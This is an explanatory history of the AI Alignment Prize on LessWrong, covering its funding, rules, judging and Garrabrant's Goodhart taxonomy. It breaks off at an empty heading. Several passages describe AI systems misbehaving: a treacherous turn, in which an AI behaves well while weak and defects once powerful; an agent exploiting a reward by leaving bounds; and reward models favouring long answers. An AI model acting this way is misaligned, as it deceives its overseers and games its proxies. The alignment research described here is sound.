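# The AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019

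## What the prize was and the ideas needed to follow it

The AI Alignment Prize was a contest for publicly posted writing on AI alignment, the problem of giving future AI systems goals that match human ones. It ran from November 2017 to January 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning, decision theory and the dangers of advanced AI. The organisers gave 17 awards totalling $60,000 over four rounds.

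The organisers were Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it. Paul Christiano provided the money. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to research alignment at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) wrote in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* that no organisation backed the prize or was affiliated with it. They ran it through an email address and a comment thread.

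### Alignment research in late 2017

Christiano's *AI alignment topics* uses "AI alignment" to mean "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". The document appears to be the list of topics that the announcement linked to, and it sets out twenty open questions. One is how to train an AI to supply the information that a human overseer needs to evaluate its actions. Another is whether a researcher with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of how people behave would have a reasonable way to work out what a human wants.

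These questions were mostly about systems that nobody had built. The most striking AI result of the season was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself for a few hours and then beat the best existing programs. Some alignment work was experimental, including a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind on training systems from human preferences. But much of the field's writing, and most of the work that later won the prize, relied on mathematics, philosophy and thought experiments.

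Few people did this work full time. The largest group devoted entirely to it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studied the mathematical foundations of reasoning and decision-making. It spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017, according to *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a guide for donors posted in December 2018. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a smaller group that worked on preventing suffering on a very large scale, employed two of the first round's winners. In industry, DeepMind's technical safety team had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding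 in the AI safety field* (2017). Independent bloggers, many of them readers of LessWrong, formed a loose circle around these institutions.

Spending on AI safety was growing quickly from a very low base. AI Impacts estimated that MIRI and FHI, which did almost all of the work in 2014, together spent $1.75 million that year. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some explicit safety programme, and spending had reached about $6.6 million. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, though its source describes this as a very loose guess. The industry figures are based on an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher.

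A handful of funders supplied much of this funding. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-making organisation, had awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI also had private supporters, and its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported $2.5 million from 341 donors in its latest fundraiser. Researchers without an institution had fewer sources of funding. One was Christiano, who was already making grants to them. In August 2017 he planned to allocate about $120,000 that year, typically at $10,000 per month of full-time work (Christiano, *Funding for alignment research*, 2017).

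LessWrong was in the middle of a relaunch. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had turned to other writing around 2013, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak, according to the history of the site on the EA Forum, a sister forum for the effective altruism movement. A new team rebuilt the software. The post *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* invited users to try the new site from 20 September 2017, before veteran members voted on whether to switch to it for good. If the vote had failed, the old site would probably have become an archive. The prize opened about six weeks into this trial, and several early entries carry the trial site's temporary address.

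### What the organisers wanted

In their announcement, the organisers described alignment as difficult, important and under-studied, and said the prize was meant to encourage "more and better work" on it. They accepted technical and philosophical work, as well as strategic research on related social, economic or political issues. They excluded general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, unless those dangers bore on future AI smarter than humans. When a reader asked whether people already working on alignment professionally should stand aside, the organisers replied that experts were welcome.

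They also wanted to raise the standing of blog posts as research. While the second round was open, Mowshowitz argued that many of the best ideas come from people writing on their own platforms, and said that making such writing prestigious was one of the prize's key goals. Blog posts did lack standing. For the December 2017 donors' guide, MIRI had listed posts on a specialist web forum among its main achievements of the year. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* treated them as work in progress and put off reviewing them until they became papers, on the grounds that outsiders could hardly evaluate them otherwise. A month later, two of the prize's first six awards went to people who had written posts on that forum.

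Prospective entrants shared the prejudice. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) published the first set of results in January, and one reader admitted in the comments that they had not realised a blog post could count as a legitimate entry.

Christiano's own aim may have been broader. The funder evidently wrote one of the comments under the second round's results, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of April 2018, since it refers to the prize money as money the commenter would otherwise have kept. The comment describes a long-term goal of a world where good alignment work is consistently funded and the people doing it have plenty of money. An award can serve that goal without getting new people to write, and vice versa.

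### Paying before and paying after

Most research money is awarded as grants. A funder reads proposals, picks one and pays for the work as it proceeds. In a prize competition, the funder generally waits until the work is finished and pays for the best of it. AHRQ's *What Is a Challenge Competition?* draws this contrast for applicants to the agency, which funds health research in the US. A grant funder may pay for research that comes to nothing, while a prize shifts that risk to the researcher, who may work on an essay for two months and receive nothing. A prize also spares the funder from guessing in advance who is likely to have a good idea, which is useful when some of the candidates are bloggers the funder doesn't know.

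Prizes were a fairly common reward for innovation in the 1700s. A New York Times article quoted in Hanson's *Prizes versus Grants* gives two reasons why grants later displaced them. Scientists came to need costly equipment and staff before they could discover anything, and grants were easier for both the officials who gave them and the scientists who received them. The first reason applies less to alignment theory, which mainly requires the author's time, but authors still have to find that time.

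Christiano had tried both methods. He and the researcher Katja Grace offered $10,000 over a year for charitable projects that people had already completed (Christiano and Grace, 2015, *$10k of experimental EA funding*). In return, they received "certificates of impact", a notional share in the good a project had done. In *Explaining impact purchases*, Kuhn describes selling them half of the impact of a literature review.

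The 2017 grants combined the two ideas. In Christiano's example, a researcher named Alice receives $60,000 for six months' work. Christiano later values her output at $300,000, and she chooses to sell 30% of the credit for a further $90,000, which funds her next research. One stated purpose of the scheme was to make future prizes more effective. An early grant of $10,000 went to Ryan Carey, who later won an award in the prize's fourth round.

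Prizes also differ in purpose. An inducement prize sets a goal in advance and pays whoever reaches it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) gives the example of the $25,000 that the businessman Raymond Orteig offered in 1919 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, honours something already achieved and has no specific target.

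The AI Alignment Prize had features of both inducement and recognition prizes. As with an inducement prize, the organisers announced the dates and minimum sums beforehand. But entries had to contain novel ideas about alignment, and judging them was subjective, unlike checking whether a pilot had landed in Paris. An author could also finish a nearly complete draft and enter it, and an award was then closer to recognition.

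There is little evidence on whether prizes work. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a literature review by Rethink Priorities for Open Philanthropy, found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, and it concerned patents in England in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The evidence for recognition prizes was stronger. Topics that won them went on to attract more publications, citations and new researchers. The review advised funders to prioritise prestige and visibility over very large cash rewards, which fits the organisers' hopes for blog posts better than it fits the idea of buying new research with a few thousand dollars.

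### The four rounds

The organisers published the figures for each round with its results. The figures for the last two rounds come from Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) and their closing post, *Announcement*, of January 2019. From the second round on, the announced sum was a minimum.

| Round | Open for entries | Results posted | Entries | Awards | Money announced | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
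| 1 | 3 November – 31 December 2017 | 15 January 2018 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January – 31 March 2018 | 16 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April – 30 June 2018 | 15 July 2018 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July – 31 December 2018 | 20 January 2019 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The organisers paid more than they had announced in every round except the third, for a total of $60,000 instead of the announced $35,000. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000, but this is an addition error, since the same sentence lists the four sums in the table, which add up to $60,000.

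The number of entries fell but the prize money did not, so the average award rose from $2,500 in the first round to $5,000 in the last two. The prize was still small. All 17 awards together would have paid one researcher for six months at the rate of Christiano's grants, and they came to about 0.6% of what AI Impacts expected the field to spend in 2017 alone.

### Ideas the entries took for granted

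Most of the winning entries assume the reader knows some terms from economics and computer science. An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on that information to pursue a goal. A heating system with a thermostat is a very simple agent. It measures the room's temperature and turns the boiler on or off to keep the room at 20 degrees.

A *utility function* describes what an agent wants by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities:

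EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given that action. Suppose someone leaving the house rates staying dry with empty hands at 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking the umbrella scores 8 whether or not it rains, so this person should take it. The calculation is easy once the numbers are given, but nobody knows how to write down the right ones for an AI system acting on behalf of people.

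*Reinforcement learning* is a way of training an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Teaching a dog to sit is similar. The owner cannot explain sitting to the dog, but gives it a biscuit whenever it sits, and the dog gradually sits more often.

The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. "Cycle to work if it is dry, take the bus if it is raining" is a policy for commuting. Reinforcement learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, where each term is the reward at one step. Researchers often give later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

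The last distinction is between a *true goal* and a *proxy*. A mathematics teacher wants pupils to understand the subject but cannot observe understanding directly, so the teacher sets an exam. Understanding is the true goal and the exam mark is the proxy. Marks are a reasonable guide as long as nobody tries too hard to raise them. If the teacher drills the class on past papers for a year, marks may go up while understanding stays the same. Any reward or utility function that a designer can write down is likely to be a proxy, and a capable AI system may pursue it much harder than any teacher pursues exam results.

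## The rules, the judging and the feedback

In the first round, entries had to contain novel ideas about alignment and appear online for the first time between 3 November and 31 December 2017. Mowshowitz and Slepnev set no minimum or maximum length, reasoning that important ideas can be short. Entrants had until 9pm Pacific time on the last day to post a link in the comments under the announcement or send it by email.

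The organisers promised a total of $5,000, split among one to five winners. First place would receive at least $2,500, second place at least $1,000 and any other place at least $500. Judging would be subjective, and Christiano would make the final decision.

The prize did not cover the dangers of existing systems, though the organisers considered these understudied too. A study of errors in a 2017 face-recognition program, for example, would normally not have qualified. The organisers were open to sceptics and, in reply to a reader's question, said that a paper arguing that alignment is a smaller problem than people think could qualify.

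Entrants took the publication dates seriously. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at FRI, submitted two pieces from November and December but left out a third, which he had updated in December but first uploaded in September. Entrants could submit an expanded version of an older post. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI pointed the judges to an earlier, shorter version of the post that went on to win him first prize, so that they could assess only what was new.

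The organisers were relaxed about what counted as publishing, and accepted a shared Google document and a Tumblr post. Entries were supposed to be links, so one entrant, Joseph Shipman, revived a blog after four years. Another typed an essay into the comment thread.

### Changes in later rounds

The second round kept the same rules, but Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano raised the minimum for first place to $5,000, where it stayed until the prize ended.

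The first two rounds accepted only work that first appeared while the round was open. In April 2018, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) opened the third round to anything posted since 1 January 2018 that nobody had submitted to an earlier round. Some eligible posts were therefore more than three months old when the round opened, and an award for one of them could only recognize work already done. The change also helped authors who had published in the first two weeks of January, between the first round's deadline and the start of the second.

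The organisers had already been flexible in practice. In the second round they accepted a paper that had been online since December 2017, submitted alongside newer posts by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Armstrong's award was for the posts from that round.

For the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again accepted only work posted after the opening date, but they kept the round open for five and a half months because entries had fallen and they suspected that two and a half months was too short. They also asked each participant for a single entry, possibly in several parts, after several people had sent lists of entries on different topics. One participant in the second round had submitted a philosophy paper and three blog posts at once.

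It is less clear who made the final decision in each round. The organisers named Christiano as final judge in the first announcement, and Mowshowitz repeated this in a reminder in March 2018, while the second round was open. They named no final judge in any of the four results posts, three of which also opened a new round. Christiano signed the first results post with the organisers, but the other three carry only the organisers' names and credit him as the funder. He may well have remained final judge throughout, since the organisers never announced a change, but the public record supports this only for the first two rounds.

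The organisers did much of the judging themselves. When a reader asked about their role, one of them answered "Organizing and judging" and said they might bring in other judges if things went well, but they never announced any.

### How the organisers selected winners

The organisers gave most of the remaining rules in replies to questions. Teams could enter. Each person could win only once per round, but could submit as many ideas as they liked, preferably as one package. They preferred self-contained work, because an entry with many links to its author's earlier writing would be hard to judge unless that writing was well known.

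John Maxwell, an independent researcher, asked whether he could keep improving an essay after the deadline, even though the judges might already have read it. The organisers asked for a copy as it stood at the deadline, which they thought fairest to the other contestants.

In the second round, Garrabrant could not decide which of four posts to enter. The ones he considered most important had received the fewest votes from readers, so he asked the judges to pick. They accepted all four as one entry. A person could win only once per round but could win again in later rounds, and Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, another MIRI researcher, each won in three of the four rounds.

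The organisers settled the size of the prize pool after reading the entries. In the first round they tripled it, and paid six people after promising to pay at most five. Mowshowitz and colleagues told entrants in the next round that the pool would grow again if the entries surpassed expectations. This made the contest less of a straight competition, because another strong entry could add money to the pool instead of just leaving less for the others. Entrants also could not know in advance how much they were competing for.

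After the first results, a reader asked for links to all the entries. One of the organisers declined, explaining that much of the prize's value came from "restricting our signal boost to only winners", because readers had limited time and could use the awards to see which posts deserved it. Another commenter suggested publishing everything with clear labels so that people could choose what to read, but the reader who had made the request came to agree with the organisers.

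Garrabrant had thought about attention in the same way. In the third round he submitted three posts and asked the judges, if they gave him an award, to name only the ones they most wanted people to read. He thought a post named alone would get a larger boost than each of three named together.

Many of the losing entries are still linked in the comment threads, but there is no public record of those that arrived only by email. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the winners with the whole field to check how well the judges chose.

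### What the judges rewarded

In the first three rounds, Mowshowitz and the other organisers explained nearly every award in a sentence or two. In the fourth, when they paid out the most money, they listed the winners and the sums without giving reasons.

The judges often rewarded a clear way of framing a problem. Garrabrant's first prize was for breaking down a widely known idea in a new way. Alex Mennen, an independent researcher, won in the same round partly for a "neat way of thinking" about some problems in decision theory. When Kosoy won the third round, the organisers praised her research agenda as much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic.

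The organisers also valued rigour. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University won the second round with a long paper that they called detailed and rigorous. Kosoy won awards in the first two rounds for mathematical work, including proofs about how well certain learning agents perform.

Discussion of an entry also counted in its favour, although it depends on the readers as much as on the author. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the amount of good discussion as one reason for Alex Zhu's award in the second round. In the third, they were "especially happy" with the discussion that Alexander Turner's posts had generated. This probably favoured posts on LessWrong, where the judges could easily see the comments, over papers on an author's own website.

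Novelty was the only quality the rules required, but it is less prominent in the organisers' reasons for their awards. They praised Oesterheld's approach as new, but they praised Everitt and Hutter for tying together a lot of previous work, so they evidently counted a new arrangement of known ideas as novel. They could also reward part of an entry, as when Maxwell received $2,000 for the philosophical ideas in his essay even though they disliked its overall proposal.

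The deadline may have discouraged the discussion the judges wanted. Shipman pointed out during the first round that later entrants could learn from earlier entries. Someone who wanted to win therefore had a reason to wait, although the field would benefit from seeing the idea sooner. Shipman suggested that Christiano promise extra credit to authors whose entries others had built on in a valuable way. The credit would have to be large enough that entering early was not a disadvantage, but not so large that it discouraged people from building on early entries.

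The organisers never adopted such a rule. At least three of the first-round entries in the comment thread have 31 December 2017 in their web addresses, but this doesn't show that anyone waited for strategic reasons, since people often finish things on the last day.

Early entrants could get feedback in time to use it, and their posts had longer to attract discussion. For authors who wanted readers anyway, these advantages were probably worth more than seeing competing entries before submitting. They would not have reassured someone who mainly worried that a rival would take the idea and improve it.

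### The feedback emails

The organisers offered to comment on early entries so that authors could improve them before the deadline. They sent most of this feedback by email, but some of it is public. They told Garrabrant that the easiest way to improve what became the winning post was to add a simple real-world example to each section. One entrant who submitted close to the deadline received no feedback before the judging, but got some by email after asking for it under the results announcement. Other entrants who did not win an award also received feedback on request.

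People disagreed about how useful the feedback was. One first-round winner wrote that comments that engage with a piece and offer a different perspective can be almost more rewarding than money. Another reader thought the offer of feedback was a weak incentive, because anything worthwhile on LessWrong would attract comments anyway. The emails probably helped people outside the forum's usual circle most, because they had fewer knowledgeable readers.

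Slepnev found some of the email exchanges exciting and learned a lot from them, but most of his replies made the same point with small variations. On 18 January 2018, three days after the first results, he made that point in a post warning researchers to beware of black boxes.

A *black box* is something whose behaviour people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. Slepnev compared alignment research to building a bridge across a river. On the near side are materials that researchers understand and can use, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. On the far side are desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which are black boxes even though people imagine that they understand them. They would be very useful for building the bridge, but the builders cannot reach them until it is finished. A proposal to make an AI safe by giving it empathy, for example, relies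 on a component that nobody knows how to make.

Machine learning seems to offer a way round this. Developers could train a neural network on examples of human judgement until it behaved as if it had human values, without ever working out what those values are. Slepnev thought this too risky to bet the future on, and referred to three known problems:

- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a normally accurate network gets it badly wrong.
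- In a *treacherous turn*, an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is powerful enough to get its own way.
- A *nonsentient upload* would be a computer copy of a person that talks and acts like the original but feels nothing.

In all these cases, an imitation can pass many tests and still differ from the original in a way that matters. Slepnev concluded that researchers need to understand the original well enough to know that the imitation behaves as it does for the right reasons. He credited Yudkowsky with making the same argument more eloquently a decade earlier.

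The main objection came from a commenter who was evidently Maxwell, since Slepnev's reply discusses the commenter's own entry. Maxwell compared two ways of developing software. Bottom-up developers make the components first, and may make some that the final design does not need. Top-down developers start with a rough plan and fill in the components later, so they risk relying on components that nobody can build. Maxwell thought a project as important as safe AI needed people doing both.

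A rough plan can also help researchers decide what to work on. OpenAI was trying to solve the problem of adversarial examples. Maxwell suggested asking whether anyone could build a safe AI if OpenAI succeeded, and if not, what else would be missing. The answer would indicate how useful that work was compared with other research.

On this view, saying that an early plan contains black boxes is a weak objection, because all of its components are vague at that stage. Critics should instead argue that the finished system would not do what people need, that nobody could make a certain component secure, or that one component is as difficult as the whole project. Replacing one impossible problem with several extremely difficult ones is progress. Maxwell added that contests suited top-down work, since academic journals already publish bottom-up work.

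Slepnev replied that software was a poor comparison. He mentioned a programmer who had spent weeks trying to write a Sudoku solver and then stopped. Good development habits had not made up for not knowing about backtracking search, a standard method for such problems. Slepnev considered alignment closer to fundamental science, where understanding comes step by step. He thought the beginning of Maxwell's essay contained several such steps, but many pages of software design followed, and even reading them carefully had not advanced his understanding of alignment. "That's the criterion I use," he wrote. He wondered whether the organisers should tell contestants to advance understanding a little instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once.

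This is the clearest statement of a judging standard that any of the judges gave, and it fits the awards fairly well, since most went to work that clarified or proved something limited. But it depends on what the individual judge already understands, and Christiano may not have shared it. It also doesn't fully answer Maxwell, who had asked how researchers should decide which inch of the frontier is worth advancing. Sketching a rough design for the whole system is one way to decide, even if the design teaches an expert reader nothing else.

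Another reader asked whether people could ever do without black boxes, since human values may be too complex for anyone to write down and fully understand, in which case machine learning would have to capture them. Perhaps researchers could instead prove something about the training method, and so trust the result without knowing everything the system had learned. One reply agreed that this was a real distinction and gave the example of Christiano's proposal HCH, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves. Strong arguments that such a method works might be enough, even if the trained system remained opaque. Another reply called this possible but very hard. Slepnev's warning is most convincing for black boxes about which researchers can prove or argue nothing.

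### Judging without fixed criteria

The organisers did not add Slepnev's test to the rules. Their later announcements were as broad as before about the work they wanted. In the March 2018 reminder, Mowshowitz referred people who wanted more guidance to the first round's winners.

In April 2018, after a dispute about whether work already under way should win, one of the organisers asked for suggestions for a rule. A commenter advised against writing one, arguing that prizes and grants should have only the rules they need for basic logistics. The commenter wanted the rest to be "illegible", meaning that outsiders cannot reduce it to a formula, because any published criterion is a proxy for good research and entrants would start to optimise for it. If the organisers had awarded points for discussion, for example, entrants could have asked their friends to leave comments.

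Subjective judging also allowed the organisers to reward things they had not thought of in advance, such as the philosophical ideas in an essay whose main proposal they disliked. It was also easy to run, since it required no panel or scoring system. The most obvious alternative was to count readers' votes, but votes can be misleading too, as Garrabrant's ranking of his own posts suggests.

However, the lack of criteria made things harder for potential entrants. One reader of the first announcement could not tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted, so hesitated to spend time on an entry. The reader had also overlooked the link to Christiano's list of topics at first because it was so small, and wondered what chance an amateur would have against professionals. Two people suggested that the organisers list existing articles that would have made a good shortlist. From the second round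 on, entrants could use the earlier winning entries as examples, but these showed only what had succeeded. Entrants who lost had to rely on a private email to find out why.

Outsiders also had little reason to trust the results unless they trusted the judges. Most entries were public and named their authors, so the judges usually knew whose work they were reading. There is no evidence that they favoured people they knew, but nobody can rule it out without scores or a shortlist. That may be acceptable for a prize of this size. It is harder to see what the organisers gained by not giving reasons for the decisions in the last round. Other researchers could have learned what the judges valued from a few sentences on each decision, which would not have given entrants a formula to exploit.

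Christiano ran a separate contest in the spring of 2018 that was just as subjective but much more specific. In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. The approach, *iterated amplification*, starts with a person who answers difficult questions by breaking them into smaller ones and passing these to AI assistants. Developers then train a new assistant to perform as well as the person and the assistants do together, and repeat the process with the new assistant. The hope is that each new assistant will be more capable than the last and will still try to help people.

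Christiano invited entries until 20 April and accepted work that was already public. He did not promise that his decisions would be "defensible", and warned that the contest was not meant to be fair. He said the best arguments would raise a problem, explore the natural ways to fix it, and show that these fail. He also listed several obstacles that he thought might defeat the approach. One was that some important parts of human thinking might be too large for an AI to learn safely in one piece, but impossible to divide safely into smaller ones.

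Christiano split the money between three people and gave a short reason for each choice. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post, and the discussion around it, on the difficulty of teaching an AI in small pieces to accept correction from its operators. Christiano's approach tries to limit the damage from malicious inputs by showing each part of the system only a little information at a time. A forum user called eric_langlois received $3,000 for a comment arguing that the parts together could probably still carry out any program hidden in the input, even if no single part had been corrupted. William_S received the remaining $2,000 for clearly explaining a constraint on the design, which Christiano classed as clarification rather than a new observation. Christiano found the process useful for clarifying his own thinking and finding where he needed to explain the approach better.

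## Round one, first prize: four ways a measure fails when it is optimised

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, posted in December 2017, won $5,000, a third of the first round's money. Garrabrant has said that the prize got him to finish it. The post is about Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on them to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Garrabrant argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, which need different remedies.

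In the comments, readers helped supply the simple examples the organisers had asked for, with a set of cases about basketball. A coach wants good players (the true goal) and uses height as the proxy.

### The regressional type

Tall people tend to be better at basketball, and height really does help. But when Garrabrant wrote, the league's most valuable player was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not have been as good. In the simplest model, the proxy is the true goal plus some unrelated noise:

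proxy = true goal + noise

An option with a very high proxy score is usually both good and lucky, so anyone who selects for the proxy also selects for luck. Suppose the true goal and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. The best estimate of the true value, given a proxy score of *m*, is then

E(true goal | proxy = m) = m × Var(true goal) / (Var(true goal) + Var(noise))

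where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2, and a proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. If the noise has four times the variance of the true goal, the fraction is 1/5, and the same score predicts only 0.8. The other 3.2 points are luck.

It still makes sense to pick the top scorer. With equal variances, a score of 6 predicts a true value of 3, which is better than the 2 predicted by a score of 4. Garrabrant therefore advised people facing only this problem to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy score and to look for a less noisy proxy. Anyone who also needs an accurate estimate can calculate it from the formula, or choose with one proxy and measure the winner with another whose errors are independent. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they set aside data for testing. Garrabrant considered this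 type the most benign and the hardest to avoid, since every inexact proxy produces it.

### The extremal type

Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but that trend would not have held for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m). His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Extreme values of a proxy such as height can have unusual causes, and the pattern that holds for ordinary values may then fail.

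Garrabrant gave a mathematical example in which this differs in kind from noise. With some numbers filled in, the proxy and the true goal both have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.8. A proxy score of 3 predicts a true value of 2.4, and a score of 4.9 predicts 3.9. So far the effect is purely regressional, and a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true value.

Now suppose that nothing can exist outside a circle of radius 5, so the squares of the two values never add up to more than 25. Almost all points lie well inside the circle, so someone studying ordinary data would hardly notice the limit. A score of 3 still predicts a true value of about 2.4. But at a score of 4.9 the true value cannot be above 1, and at 5 it has to be 0. Noise alone would only make the chosen points less good than their scores suggest, but with this limit, someone who draws more and more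 points and always keeps the one with the highest proxy score will find better points at first and then worse ones.

The remedy is to choose an option whose proxy score is high but still within the range where people learned to trust the proxy. Garrabrant mentioned regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions, and quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions.

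He also gave the example of sugar. People evolved to like it when it was scarce and a sign of good food, and now eat too much of it. One reader objected that a pattern failing outside the range of the data is not Goodhart's law. Garrabrant agreed that such failures don't always count, but argued that they do when optimisation has made the proxy extreme, because the optimisation then causes the failure.

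### The causal type

In Garrabrant's model, the proxy and the true goal are correlated because the goal causes the proxy, or because something else causes both. Raising the proxy in some other way then has no effect on the goal. His own example was a person who wants to be taller, sees that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. In another example, an imaginary college team notices that tall people play better and gives all its players high heels, and the players become slower and injure their feet.

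This failure disappears if people select instead of intervening. Recruiting tall players helps a team, but making its existing players taller with shoes does not. Choosing between finished algorithms by their test results also avoids this failure, because the choice doesn't change how they perform. People who have to change the proxy itself can first use statistical methods to check that it causes the goal. Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example and thought most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise. Language models have since become an example, because systems that score their answers often favour long ones.

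### The adversarial type

Coaches prefer tall players, so players exaggerate their height. One reader quoted a newspaper article in which a Stanford graduate recalled telling the university's sports office that he wanted to be seven feet tall, and he had been listed at that height ever since.

Here a second agent has its own goal, which competes with the first person's for the same resources. If the agent knows which proxy the first person is optimising, it has a reason to make high proxy scores coincide with what it wants. Garrabrant put the treacherous turn in this category, treating an AI system's obedience while it is weak as the proxy for permanent obedience.

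Garrabrant thought this was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and he offered few defences against it. An employer can keep performance measures secret from employees, but this is unlikely to work against an adversary much more intelligent than people. He also suggested choosing a very simple proxy, such as reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimising it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything to the plan. He stressed that this was not a good plan, partly because the fastest trip might accelerate hard enough to kill the passengers.

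### The 2018 paper

David Manheim, a doctoral student who had written about why measurement is difficult, suggested in the comments that he and Garrabrant formalise the idea. A few months later they published *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which kept the four names and defined a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. They imagined a regulator who allows only those states of a system in which the proxy exceeds some threshold. This selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects also require the regulator to change the system, and adversarial effects require another agent.

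They divided the extremal type in two. In *model insufficiency*, the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right for ordinary values, like a straight line drawn through a short piece of a curve. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate up to the speed it was built for may read too low above it.

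The paper splits the causal type into three kinds of intervention, in which a regulator acts on a common cause of the goal and the proxy, on a step between them, or on the proxy directly. If a teacher trains pupils in general exam technique, which is a common cause of their marks in two different tests, a mark in one test may then reveal less about the other. A teacher who alters the marks is manipulating the proxy directly. The paper also points out that causal failures do not require ignorance. Someone may understand perfectly how wind speed varies from place to place and still build so many windmills that they slow the wind.

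Manheim and Garrabrant changed the adversarial type the most. They separated agents that already have conflicting goals from agents whose goals the regulator has changed with incentives. They called the second case a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes.

One of their models shows how an agent can exploit a proxy without altering it. The regulator's proxy is again the true goal plus noise. The agent favours states where the noise multiplied by the state's value to the agent is high. A state with noise of 2 and a value of 3 scores 6, but so does one with noise of −2 and a value of −3, which is bad for the agent. If the noise averages zero, this strategy alone gains the agent nothing. But the regulator then keeps only states with high proxy scores, where the noise is usually positive. This removes most of the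 states with negative noise, and those that remain are mostly good for the agent.

### Objections to the four types

A LessWrong writer later objected that the regressional type is not what Goodhart meant. If seven-foot players are on average better than shorter ones, height is an imperfect measure, but no worse at the top of the range than elsewhere. The formula above supports this. With equal variances, the expected true value is half the proxy score, whether that score is 1 or 6, so the relationship does not break down at high scores. The writer preferred to reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation produces. Manheim and Garrabrant had partly conceded the point in a footnote, where they explained that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed.

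The same writer thought the adversarial type too broad. It is also defined in terms of agents, while the others are defined statistically, which makes it hard to show that the types cover every case without overlapping. The writer came to accept the mixed definitions as perhaps the best possible, but still wanted finer categories for cases where one party sets another's incentives. For instance, a reward can favour the right final result and still push an agent the wrong way at first. In one experiment, an agent learning to cross a room collected mostly penalties, and walking out of bounds ended the attempt without penalty, so it learned to leave as quickly as possible.

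Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had addressed some of this and had made clear that the adversarial type needed more work. He had since concluded that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. He added that some of these failures involve no delegation, as when several people overuse a shared resource. On the regressional type, he referred the writer to the paper and his own later posts.

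Manheim's reply implies that the types can overlap. A player who lies about his height is manipulating a proxy, which is a causal failure, and he has a motive, which makes it adversarial too. The adversarial type is defined by who has a reason to break the link between proxy and goal, while the other types describe how it breaks. This overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to sort every failure into exactly one category, but much less of one for a designer using the list to look for weaknesses. The regressional type is also useful, even if Goodhart meant something else. If ordinary noise were the only problem, the true score would keep rising with the proxy, which researchers can test.

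### Over-optimised reward models

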